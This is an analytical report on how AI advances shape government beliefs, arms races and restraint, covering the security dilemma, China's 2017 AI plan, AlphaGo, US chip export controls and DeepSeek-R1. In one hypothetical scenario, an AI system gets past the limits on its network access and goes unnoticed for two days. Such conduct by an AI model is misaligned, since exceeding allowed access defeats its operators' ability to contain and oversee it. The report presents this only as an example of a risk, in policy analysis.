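# How AI Progress Changes Governments' Views of AI, and Whether It Leads to Arms Races or Restraint

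## Government beliefs about AI, races and restraint

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been part of foreign and defence policy since the late 2010s. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). AI systems now do technical work in software, security research, mathematics and AI research. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, may come to see these systems as a source of national power, a danger, or both.

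An advance in AI changes government policy in two steps. Officials must first hear of it and change their beliefs, and those beliefs must then change what the government does, such as what it funds, what it forbids its companies to sell abroad, or what it is willing to discuss with a rival. Officials may disbelieve reports of a large advance and leave policy as it is, or change policy because they believe reports of a small or even imaginary one.

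Officials do not always know what to make of an advance in AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with senior national security leaders, conducted for the AI company OpenAI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said that decision-makers were hearing both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought that officials lacked "visceral belief" rather than information. OpenAI has an interest in officials taking AI seriously, and the interviews are individual accounts rather than a survey, but the interviewees are describing confusion within the national security institutions themselves.

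Governments can act on beliefs about AI that are false. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) published by the research organisation RAND. A government might launch a preventive attack because it fears that a rival is close to building an AI that could disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, even if no AI could ever do this.

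A government *escalates* when it takes a measure to gain an advantage or deny one to a rival, and the measure gives the rival reason to respond. It shows *restraint* when it deliberately limits its own development or use of AI, alone or by agreement. It can do both at once, for instance by keeping a dangerous system off the open market while giving its intelligence services access to it.

In this report, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans across most domains, although the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Experts have not agreed on one definition of AGI. Contributors to the RAND collection each chose their own, and its editors found that most definitions included human-level or better performance on useful tasks,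 the ability to do a wide range of tasks, and some autonomy.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give anyone such a lead over a state with a well-protected nuclear force. He argues that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network.

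### Four beliefs that an advance can change

News of an advance can change a government's mind about four different things:

- how much AI matters to national power;
- who is ahead;
- what the rival intends;
- how dangerous the technology is to everyone, including the state that builds it.

An official can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, an official may think that AI is very important and quite safe, or that a rival is far ahead but harmless.

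Governments' beliefs about who is ahead in AI rest on poor evidence. A government cannot count the quality of an algorithm the way it counts aircraft and tanks. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that it is hard to see how a country could find out whose drone-swarm software is better without fighting. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, adds that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that selective use of them can support any story.

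Being ahead in AI can mean having the most advanced models or making the best military use of them. Scharre supposes a gap of six to twelve months between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, and puts the US military at least five years behind the frontier in using AI. On those figures, the laboratories' lead matters little on a battlefield, where the advantage goes to the army that learns to use the technology.

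The experts in the RAND collection disagree about the effects of such uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous one because states will misjudge each other during it, and she concludes that a faster and more open race might be calmer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety.

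A hypothetical example shows how the four beliefs can diverge. Suppose a company in country A announces that its newest system took nine days to find a way to train AI at a tenth of the usual cost. The company also admits that the system got past the limits on its network access on the sixth day, and that engineers noticed only two days later.

In country B, the finance ministry concludes that AI matters more than it had thought and proposes to double research funding. The intelligence service, which had estimated that A was six months ahead of B, now estimates two years and asks for permission to steal the method. A week later, A's government classifies the method. Officials in A see this as ordinary caution, but B's defence ministry takes it as a sign that A means to use its lead. B's AI scientists work with similar systems and expect the same breakout at home, so they want strict testing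 rules and a call to their counterparts in A.

Each of these offices has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the same news. Most of them advise B to hurry, while the scientists advise it to slow down. Even the scientists' advice depends on the other beliefs, because a pause looks foolish to a minister who expects A to use the time to extend its lead.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a time when influential people took seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive, even one to give an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, also reviewed there, conclude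 that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Belief in a shared danger made the offer possible. It failed partly because of distrust of the other side's intentions, but secrecy and American domestic politics also contributed, so the episode cannot show how much each belief mattered.

### What makes a technology strategic

Officials call many technologies "strategic", often without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a definition: an asset is strategic if the nation's welfare in competition with other states requires attention to it from the highest levels of government. They express this as a product of three factors:

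Strategic level of an asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military use. Externality means the benefits or harms of a decision to people other than the firm or military service making it. Because of these side effects, a firm or service left to itself will invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalization means how much the side effects help or hurt one nation relative to its rivals, instead of spreading to all of them. It does not refer here to state ownership.

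Because the factors multiply, a low score on any one of them makes the overall score low. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but almost any state can buy or build them, so they score near zero on externality. Publications in basic science are important and benefit people far beyond their authors, but rivals can read them too. With invented scores between 0 and 1, a technology rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.08 overall, while one rated 0.5 on every factor scores about 0.13. Adding the ratings instead would rank the first technology higher.

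Ding and Dafoe then describe three ways in which such externalities arise, and find all of them in AI.

| Logic | How it works | Historical case | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Early entrants build up advantages that keep others out | Aircraft engines since 1945 | Platforms whose users supply data, which improves the models and attracts more users |
| Infrastructure | Benefits spread across the economy or the armed forces, and the investor cannot collect them | American railways, 1850–1890 | AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity |
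| Dependency | Few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary can cut off supply | Nitrates for German explosives, which the British blockade stopped in the First World War | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |

They consider the infrastructure logic the most important for AI and complain that the dependency logic gets disproportionate attention. Their historical example is radar, where Germany had an early lead but its navy kept its work from the air force. When British bombers came two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up. Britain built its radar sets into a working air defence system.

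The logics can also conflict. American firms held about half the world market for chip-making machines when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell these machines to China exploits China's dependency, but American firms lose revenue that their European and Japanese competitors may gain.

AI that does technical work changes the inputs to this formula. It raises importance, because a system that speeds up research does so in every field at once. Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the world would have made a century's worth of advances in finding submarines, and the United States would not yet have sent the last of its planned Columbia-class missile submarines on its first deployment. Nuclear deterrence depends on these submarines being hard to find. The factor of ten is an assumption, but the example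 shows why an official might care about an AI that has never been used in a weapon.

AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, may also make leads in AI more cumulative. If it works well, an early lead helps to produce a larger one.

Nationalization is harder to judge. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. Researchers publish and change employers, companies train models on the outputs of other companies' models, and competitors learn where to look just from an announcement that a method works. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI might be an exception, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the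 leader down.

If they are right, AI is less strategic than its importance suggests. But governments can influence how much of AI's benefits stay at home, and they try to keep them there through secrecy and export controls. A government that believes AI is strategic may therefore take measures that make it more so.

Ding and Dafoe's formula for strategic assets leaves out dangers that all countries share. In their table of examples, ozone scores high on importance and externality but zero on nationalization, and an AI system that nobody can control would score the same way. Neither is "strategic" in their sense, though such things may well deserve a government's attention. A ministry that plans with this concept alone will see reasons to compete and may overlook reasons to cooperate.

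### The security dilemma

A government's beliefs about its rival's intentions depend partly on the security dilemma, which exists even between states that want no war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account. No authority stands above states to enforce promises, and many of the ways one state makes itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy large enough for that could also raid coasts and seize colonies. German leaders knew that their trade and colonies were vulnerable to it, whatever Britain intended.

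Jervis explains the difficulty with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same way:

1. all cooperate and share the stag;
2. he takes a rabbit while the others stay at their posts;
3. everyone chases rabbits;
4. he stays at his post while another runs off.

In a stag hunt, every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will cooperate will go for the rabbit. For states, the stag is joint disarmament, and the worst outcome is being disarmed among armed neighbours. The Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the ranking of the top two outcomes, so each player would most like to cheat while the other cooperates, and in a single round cheating is the only rational choice.

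Whether AI is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what governments believe. Two governments are in a Stag Hunt if both think an uncontrolled system would ruin its owner along with everyone else, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each thinks the winner would keep a lasting advantage.

Jervis holds that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, tried to supervise other countries' politics. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got there first, but the programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Jervis notes that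 leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

Governments' fears can also narrow the choices they consider. A British army memorandum of 1903 on building a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border covered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both built. It recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

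*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether defence has the advantage over offence and whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. When attack is easier than defence, a state that waits may lose everything, so it arms early and reads ambiguous signs as threats. When the same forces serve both purposes, a peaceful state cannot show its intentions by what it buys, because an aggressive state could buy the same forces and call them defensive. The dilemma is worst when both are true, because each state then needs forces that its neighbour has good reason to fear.

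Changing these conditions does not always help. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, both aggressive and peaceful states will choose defensive forces, so this choice reveals little about their intentions. He argues that states can safely reveal good intentions only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

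Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe the two as deeply integrated and often functionally identical. For example, a system that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or an intelligence service exploit them.

The balance between attack and defence is less clear. Scharre told Rodriguez that he could see arguments both ways. Cheap explosive drone boats let Ukraine neutralise Russia's Black Sea fleet, which suggests that attack has become easier. On land, though, drones overhead make it nearly impossible to gather troops for an assault without being seen, and the front lines have hardly moved.

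Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, observes, however, that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will respond, and that making a rival less secure can deter it. The security dilemma explains how two states can end up worse off without either wanting it, but whether they do depends on how the rival responds.

### AI races and arms races

In an *arms race*, rivals build up military capability in response to each other. In an *AI race*, each side speeds up its AI development because it fears or expects that the other will get ahead. An AI race is broader because it can involve companies, universities and power stations without producing any new weapons.

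Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by the rivalry itself. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

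The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since their capabilities are roughly comparable and their policies depend on each other. They do not meet his condition on spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent in his 2025 interview with Rodriguez, relying on Bloomberg's work from a few years earlier.

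AI's small share of the budget doesn't show how fast AI spending is growing, but the 2020 figures still support him. For AI spending alone to lift the growth of the whole budget from 5 to 10 per cent, it would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion in a single year. This also points to a weakness in Wallace's threshold, which suits expensive weapons such as battleships and missiles. Software could change what an army can do long before it had much effect on total spending.

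A more basic reply is that states can race for a general-purpose technology outside their defence budgets. Private companies do most of the spending, and they compete for revenue and market share. Scharre grants this. He writes that adding private investment would give larger figures but make the competition even less of an *arms* race, and he allows that nations "may very well be in a technology race".

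He also gives the best evidence that such a race can matter more than an arms race. Around 1790, Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900, after industrialisation, Europe made 62 per cent and China 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Hatz finds that scholars tend to share the view that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications.

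Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race". They argue that a race has a finish line and AI has none, unless one power uses its lead to conquer or permanently disable the other. The objection is weaker against a definition based on what each side fears or expects, because two governments can speed each other up toward a finish line that does not exist.

American officials talk as if countries are in an AI race. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan makes dominance in a global race its primary goal, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. Arbel and Tokson think such talk can create the security dilemma that officials claim already exists, since each side's investment looks to the other like proof of hostile intent.

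As early as 2019, Scharre's chief worry, expressed in Foreign Affairs, was that the perception of a race would lead every country to field unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives a precedent from before AI, the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign rival.

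## AlphaGo, China's 2017 plan and what Beijing seeks now

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program from Google's London AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player who was then the best in the world. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Western writers have often called AlphaGo the "Sputnik moment" behind that plan, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

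AlphaGo used neural networks to judge board positions (value networks) and choose moves (policy networks). DeepMind trained them on human experts' games and then on games the program played against itself. The program could only play Go, but it found tactics that no human player had anticipated. Quartz noted that as recently as 2014, people had expected a machine to need another decade to play this well.

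Chinese censors banned websites from streaming the Ke Jie match live, although official media covered it at length. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) presents the ban as an attempt to hide the champion's humiliation. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, the defence analyst Elsa Kania (2017) suggests that the censors may have wanted to keep Google off the screen, since the company had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking, and China still blocked its services. The ban is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese leaders thought about AI.

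The earlier match, against Lee, made a clear impression on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Kania found that it led to high-level seminars and symposiums. PLA strategists, who usually learn from other countries' wars, drew lessons from the game. One commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield. The strategists reasoned that a machine able to out-plan a Go master could also help a general to command. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought and keeping a person in the decision chain becomes a liability.

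The analogy between Go and war is weak in that both Go players see the whole board and the rules never change, while a commander has to guess where the enemy is and what he will do. Some PLA writers were also cautious about AI. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) quotes a warning that AI is not "all powerful" and says she found no settled official view of AI within the PLA.

### The plan of July 2017

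The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these goals:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
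| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | China as the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. To meet the targets for the core industry, China would have had to expand it by about 21 per cent a year throughout the 2020s.

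China's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", but Beijing also hoped that AI would revive economic growth, help to care for an ageing population and warn the authorities of changes in the public mood. The military uses listed in the plan were support for commanders' decisions, simulation and war-gaming, and equipment. The plan ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, but acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It left companies to choose which technical approaches to follow.

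In the same document, the State Council warned that AI might destroy jobs, invade privacy and cause trouble in international relations, and said China therefore had to keep it "safe, reliable, and controllable". It gave figures for industrial growth but none for safety.

### Whether AlphaGo was a Sputnik moment

The claim that the Go matches led to this plan comes largely from two professors who had advised the government on AI and spoke anonymously to the New York Times. Quartz wrote that the defeats "played a role" in China's ambitions, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, wrote more strongly that the games had "galvanized" politicians. Both were relaying the Times report, so neither is independent evidence. The professors had helped shape the plan and were well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check their recollections.

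Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, applied the Sputnik comparison to people in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district. In a passage that the Asia Society published, he describes how AlphaGo's victories challenged and inspired them. Entrepreneurs there may well have felt a shock that ministers did not.

Later accounts disagree about which AlphaGo match shocked China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) dates the shock to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, and the Star Tribune to Ke Jie's on 27 May 2017. Ke's defeat is unlikely to have prompted the 2017 plan, because it left only six weeks to write a document that covers subjects from brain science to pensions. If a match did prompt the plan, it was probably the one against Lee, 16 months before the plan.

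By then the Chinese government already had plans for AI. Most of this chronology comes from Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*:

- **May 2015:** The government issues Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that includes robotics and intelligent manufacturing. In the same year the head of the search company Baidu starts to campaign for a "China Brain" programme.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
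- **May 2016:** The government issues a three-year plan to build up an AI industry.
- **August 2016:** A national science plan makes big data and robotics priorities. The science ministry later adds a project called "AI 2.0".
- **October 2016:** The Obama administration publishes a strategic plan for AI research, one of its three reports on AI.
- **Spring 2017:** Premier Li Keqiang mentions AI in the government's work report for the first time, and Baidu opens a national deep-learning laboratory.
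- **May 2017:** AlphaGo beats Ke Jie.
- **July 2017:** The State Council releases its plan.

One rival explanation is that officials were joining something already under way. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. This explains why China had an AI policy in 2017, but not why a three-year industrial programme grew, in little more than a year, into a bid to lead the world.

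The American strategy papers of October 2016 came at the right time to explain that change, and the plan's text is also consistent with this explanation. The plan's stated justification is that "the world's major developed countries" were issuing AI strategies of their own, and its opening section on China's situation never mentions AlphaGo. But the omission is weak evidence that AlphaGo had no influence, because a cabinet would be unlikely to cite a board game in a state document, especially one that a foreign company had just won against the national champion.

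A third possible explanation is the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, an Obama-era effort to keep the American military lead through robotics, autonomous systems and AI. PLA researchers followed it closely. Kania writes that their forces had fallen behind when computers and networks changed warfare, and that they feared a second "generational gap". The Conversation offers AlphaGo as an explanation for China's AI drive in general and the Third Offset for its military part. According to The National Interest's *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, PLA strategists appear to have responded to both.

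AlphaGo would probably have led officers to ask for machines that help commanders decide, while worry about the Third Offset would have led them to ask first for drones and autonomous weapons. The PLA wanted both. Its Joint Staff Department called for AI in command and decision-making, according to The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, and Kania describes work on drone swarms in the same years. The interest in command suggests that AlphaGo had some effect, although the Third Offset could also explain it, since it included data analysis and advanced computing.

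We would know much more if we had dated drafts of the plan. If the government commissioned its advisers before March 2016, AlphaGo can only have sped up their work or made it more ambitious. If the goal of leading the world by 2030 first appeared after October 2016, the American papers are the more likely prompt, especially if the drafters borrowed from them. Minutes in which civilian ministers discussed the matches would support the Sputnik account. Beijing does not normally release such records. Without them, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that AlphaGo added urgency to a policy already under way and influenced soldiers more visibly than economic planners.

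### What Beijing wants from AI now

In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. President Xi Jinping told them that China should rely on itself for core technologies such as high-end chips and direct its AI firmly towards practical applications. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. The party publishes accounts of these sessions so that lower officials know what to work on, so the accounts are good evidence of its priorities but not of what its leaders debate in private.

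China's main policy for applying AI is AI Plus, which the government first announced in 2024. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes its target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. A country could meet such a target with many cheap and reliable systems, without having the most capable model.

AI Plus is now central to the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. That count indicates attention to AI, not the plan's purpose. Among the plan's more specific provisions, Paul Triolo lists national computing clusters, cheaper computing for small firms, shared collections of training data and government purchases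 of computing services. Another contributor, Charles Sun, explains that the state influences firms by offering cheap electricity and public contracts to those that use Chinese chips, rather than by telling them which model to build. Firms then adjust before anyone orders them to.

In Ding and Dafoe's terms, Beijing mostly follows the infrastructure logic, in which a technology's benefits spread across the economy. Beijing also worries about dependency, because American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips.

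Even so, Chorzempa finds military metaphors in the plan, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and a call to win the initiative in "fierce international competition". He thinks it has a good deal in common with the American AI Action Plan of 2025. Both governments want to speed up AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition. Janes reports that the plan also explicitly gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, the idea that PLA writers were discussing at the time of AlphaGo.

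Beijing also says that it does not seek an AI arms race and that military AI must remain under human control, as Qi Haotian notes in a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). These statements do not reassure Qi, who thinks that China and the United States each fear falling behind and that neither can risk looking weak. He also says that "security dilemma" is too mild a term, because both countries want to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, not merely to protect what they have.

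China's domestic rules are better evidence of restraint than its diplomatic statements, because Chinese companies have to obey them. In the DigiChina forum, the law professor Angela Zhang describes one method in the new plan as "trigger-based regulation". Regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once they see a concrete harm. This works for fraud or bad medical advice, but much less well for a system that escapes human control, because regulators might be unable to reverse the first clear harm.

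### Whether China is racing to AGI

Many American policymakers assume that China wants to build AGI before the United States does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt it. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States, some of whom believe it and some of whom profit from it.

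Investment and chip purchases also suggest that Beijing is not sprinting to AGI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at about 23 times China's. That figure leaves out state spending, which matters more in China, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with an all-out national effort. The paper also describes Beijing as wary of buying advanced Nvidia chips even after Washington approved some sales. A government sprinting to AGI would presumably buy every chip it could, unless it feared hidden access for American spies or wanted to protect its own chipmakers, and the paper reports worries of this sort.

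The case on the other side starts with half a sentence in the new Five-Year Plan. It commits China to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording given by state news agency Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

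The Chinese term translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan prefers this reading in the DigiChina forum because the term describes a tool with many uses, while American definitions of AGI compare a system with a human mind. She adds that the government's 2026 work report omits the term, which suggests long-term interest but no urgency. Commenters in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, said that Chinese AI plans had used the same words since 2017. One replied that a five-year plan matters more because officials' promotions usually depend on it.

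Chinese experts also use the terms loosely. Lu Chuanying, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although Xinhua had used the term in English three months earlier. Lu still describes a Chinese "pathway toward AGI" based on applications, data and computing networks, whereas the American pathway is based on increasingly powerful models. If Lu is right, racing to AGI and spreading AI through the economy are partly the same strategy, because Chinese planners may expect widespread use of AI to lead to AGI.

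The companies' aims may differ from the state's. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and Chinese models are close to the frontier whatever the planners intend. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, a widely used ranking, according to the Fudan University analysts. The state also promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that researchers found the plan's tone more confident than five years earlier.

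Each side can explain most of this evidence. The very large computing clusters that the plan proposes to explore can serve millions of small firms or train one enormous model. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, which would be strange if China expected the winner to take everything. But Sun points out that releasing models openly also makes commercial sense for a company short of computing power.

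Public texts cannot settle whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. Officials write plans partly to instruct ministries and impress foreigners, and they would leave a secret AGI programme out of a five-year plan. The PLA's aims are even harder to judge because it has been "opaque about its AI strategy and intentions", according to War on the Rocks. Changes in behaviour would be better evidence. A government that had decided to race would probably gather scarce chips in one or two laboratories, even if that left less computing power for ordinary users. It might also stop companies from releasing their best models and forbid their researchers to publish.

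Part of the dispute is about what "race" means. China has been in an AI race, driven by fear of falling behind, since 2017 at the latest, and its current plan is part of that race. The claim that China is racing to build AGI is narrower, and the evidence for it is much thinner. The distinction matters because an American official could respond to a general AI race by helping American firms adopt AI faster, but might respond to a race to AGI with secrecy and a crash programme.

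Rendall and colleagues warn that a crash programme could start the race it was meant to win, because China may feel forced to join if it sees the United States racing. The 2017 plan lends this prediction some support, since its drafters argued for the plan by pointing to other governments' AI strategies.

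## American chip export controls and the release of DeepSeek-R1

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Commerce official Thea Rozman Kendler justified the rules partly by citing China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

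### Why Washington acted before ChatGPT

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the administration's thinking three weeks earlier in a speech to a technology summit, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He called three families of technology "force multipliers" for the rest: computing (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He said better hardware, algorithms and data were leading to discoveries in virtually every scientific field and driving military modernisation.

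Sullivan also raised the target for America's lead. Under what he called a "sliding scale", the government had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". If American firms moved from a tenth generation of chips to a twelfth, for example, the old approach would let them start selling the tenth to China, but under the new one their progress would be no reason to allow those sales.

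Sullivan was talking about chips and did not mention AGI. Still, a lead "as large as possible" has no upper limit, and a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to hold China back. Sullivan gave such an official more reason to worry when he praised the export controls on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that controls could not only prevent harm but also hurt adversaries and weaken their forces over time.

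The October rules required licences for:

- advanced computing chips, and computers that contain them;
- goods for Chinese supercomputers;
- equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set limits;
- work by Americans in support of such factories.

BIS would deny license applications by default if a Chinese company owned the factory. The law firm Covington described the rules in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) as a new approach to "technology containment".

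The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for its 2022 export controls. It said that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous systems, and also to commit human rights abuses. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) presents AI as one of several things that powerful computers make possible. The rules came out before ChatGPT, and no other single system seems to have prompted them. Officials acted on a forecast that computing power would matter increasingly.

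### DeepSeek-R1 and its price

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon resumed selling to China with the H800, whose connections to other chips were slowed so that it fell just outside the 2022 limits. In October 2023, BIS extended the limits to cover the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but is good at running trained models.

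In November 2024, *Whack-a-Chip* argued that hardware controls were futile. It cited Chinese companies' continued access to restricted chips and Chinese laboratories' use of better software to train state-of-the-art models on weaker, unrestricted ones. The second point is more damaging to the policy, because stricter enforcement can reduce smuggling but can't stop laboratories from improving their software.

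On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted certain allies and small orders. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would squander America's lead, as Semafor reported in *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

DeepSeek released R1 a week later, on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The company let anyone download the model and published an account of its training.

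Many news reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure actually came from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 on V3, the general model from which it made R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price for an H800. DeepSeek said in the same report that the total covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and trial experiments. The total also left out salaries, chip purchases, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That outside estimate covers the equipment of a company able to attempt such runs, rather than the cost of a single run.

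On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. The fall therefore reflected a guess about Nvidia's sales and is weak evidence of whether China had caught up.

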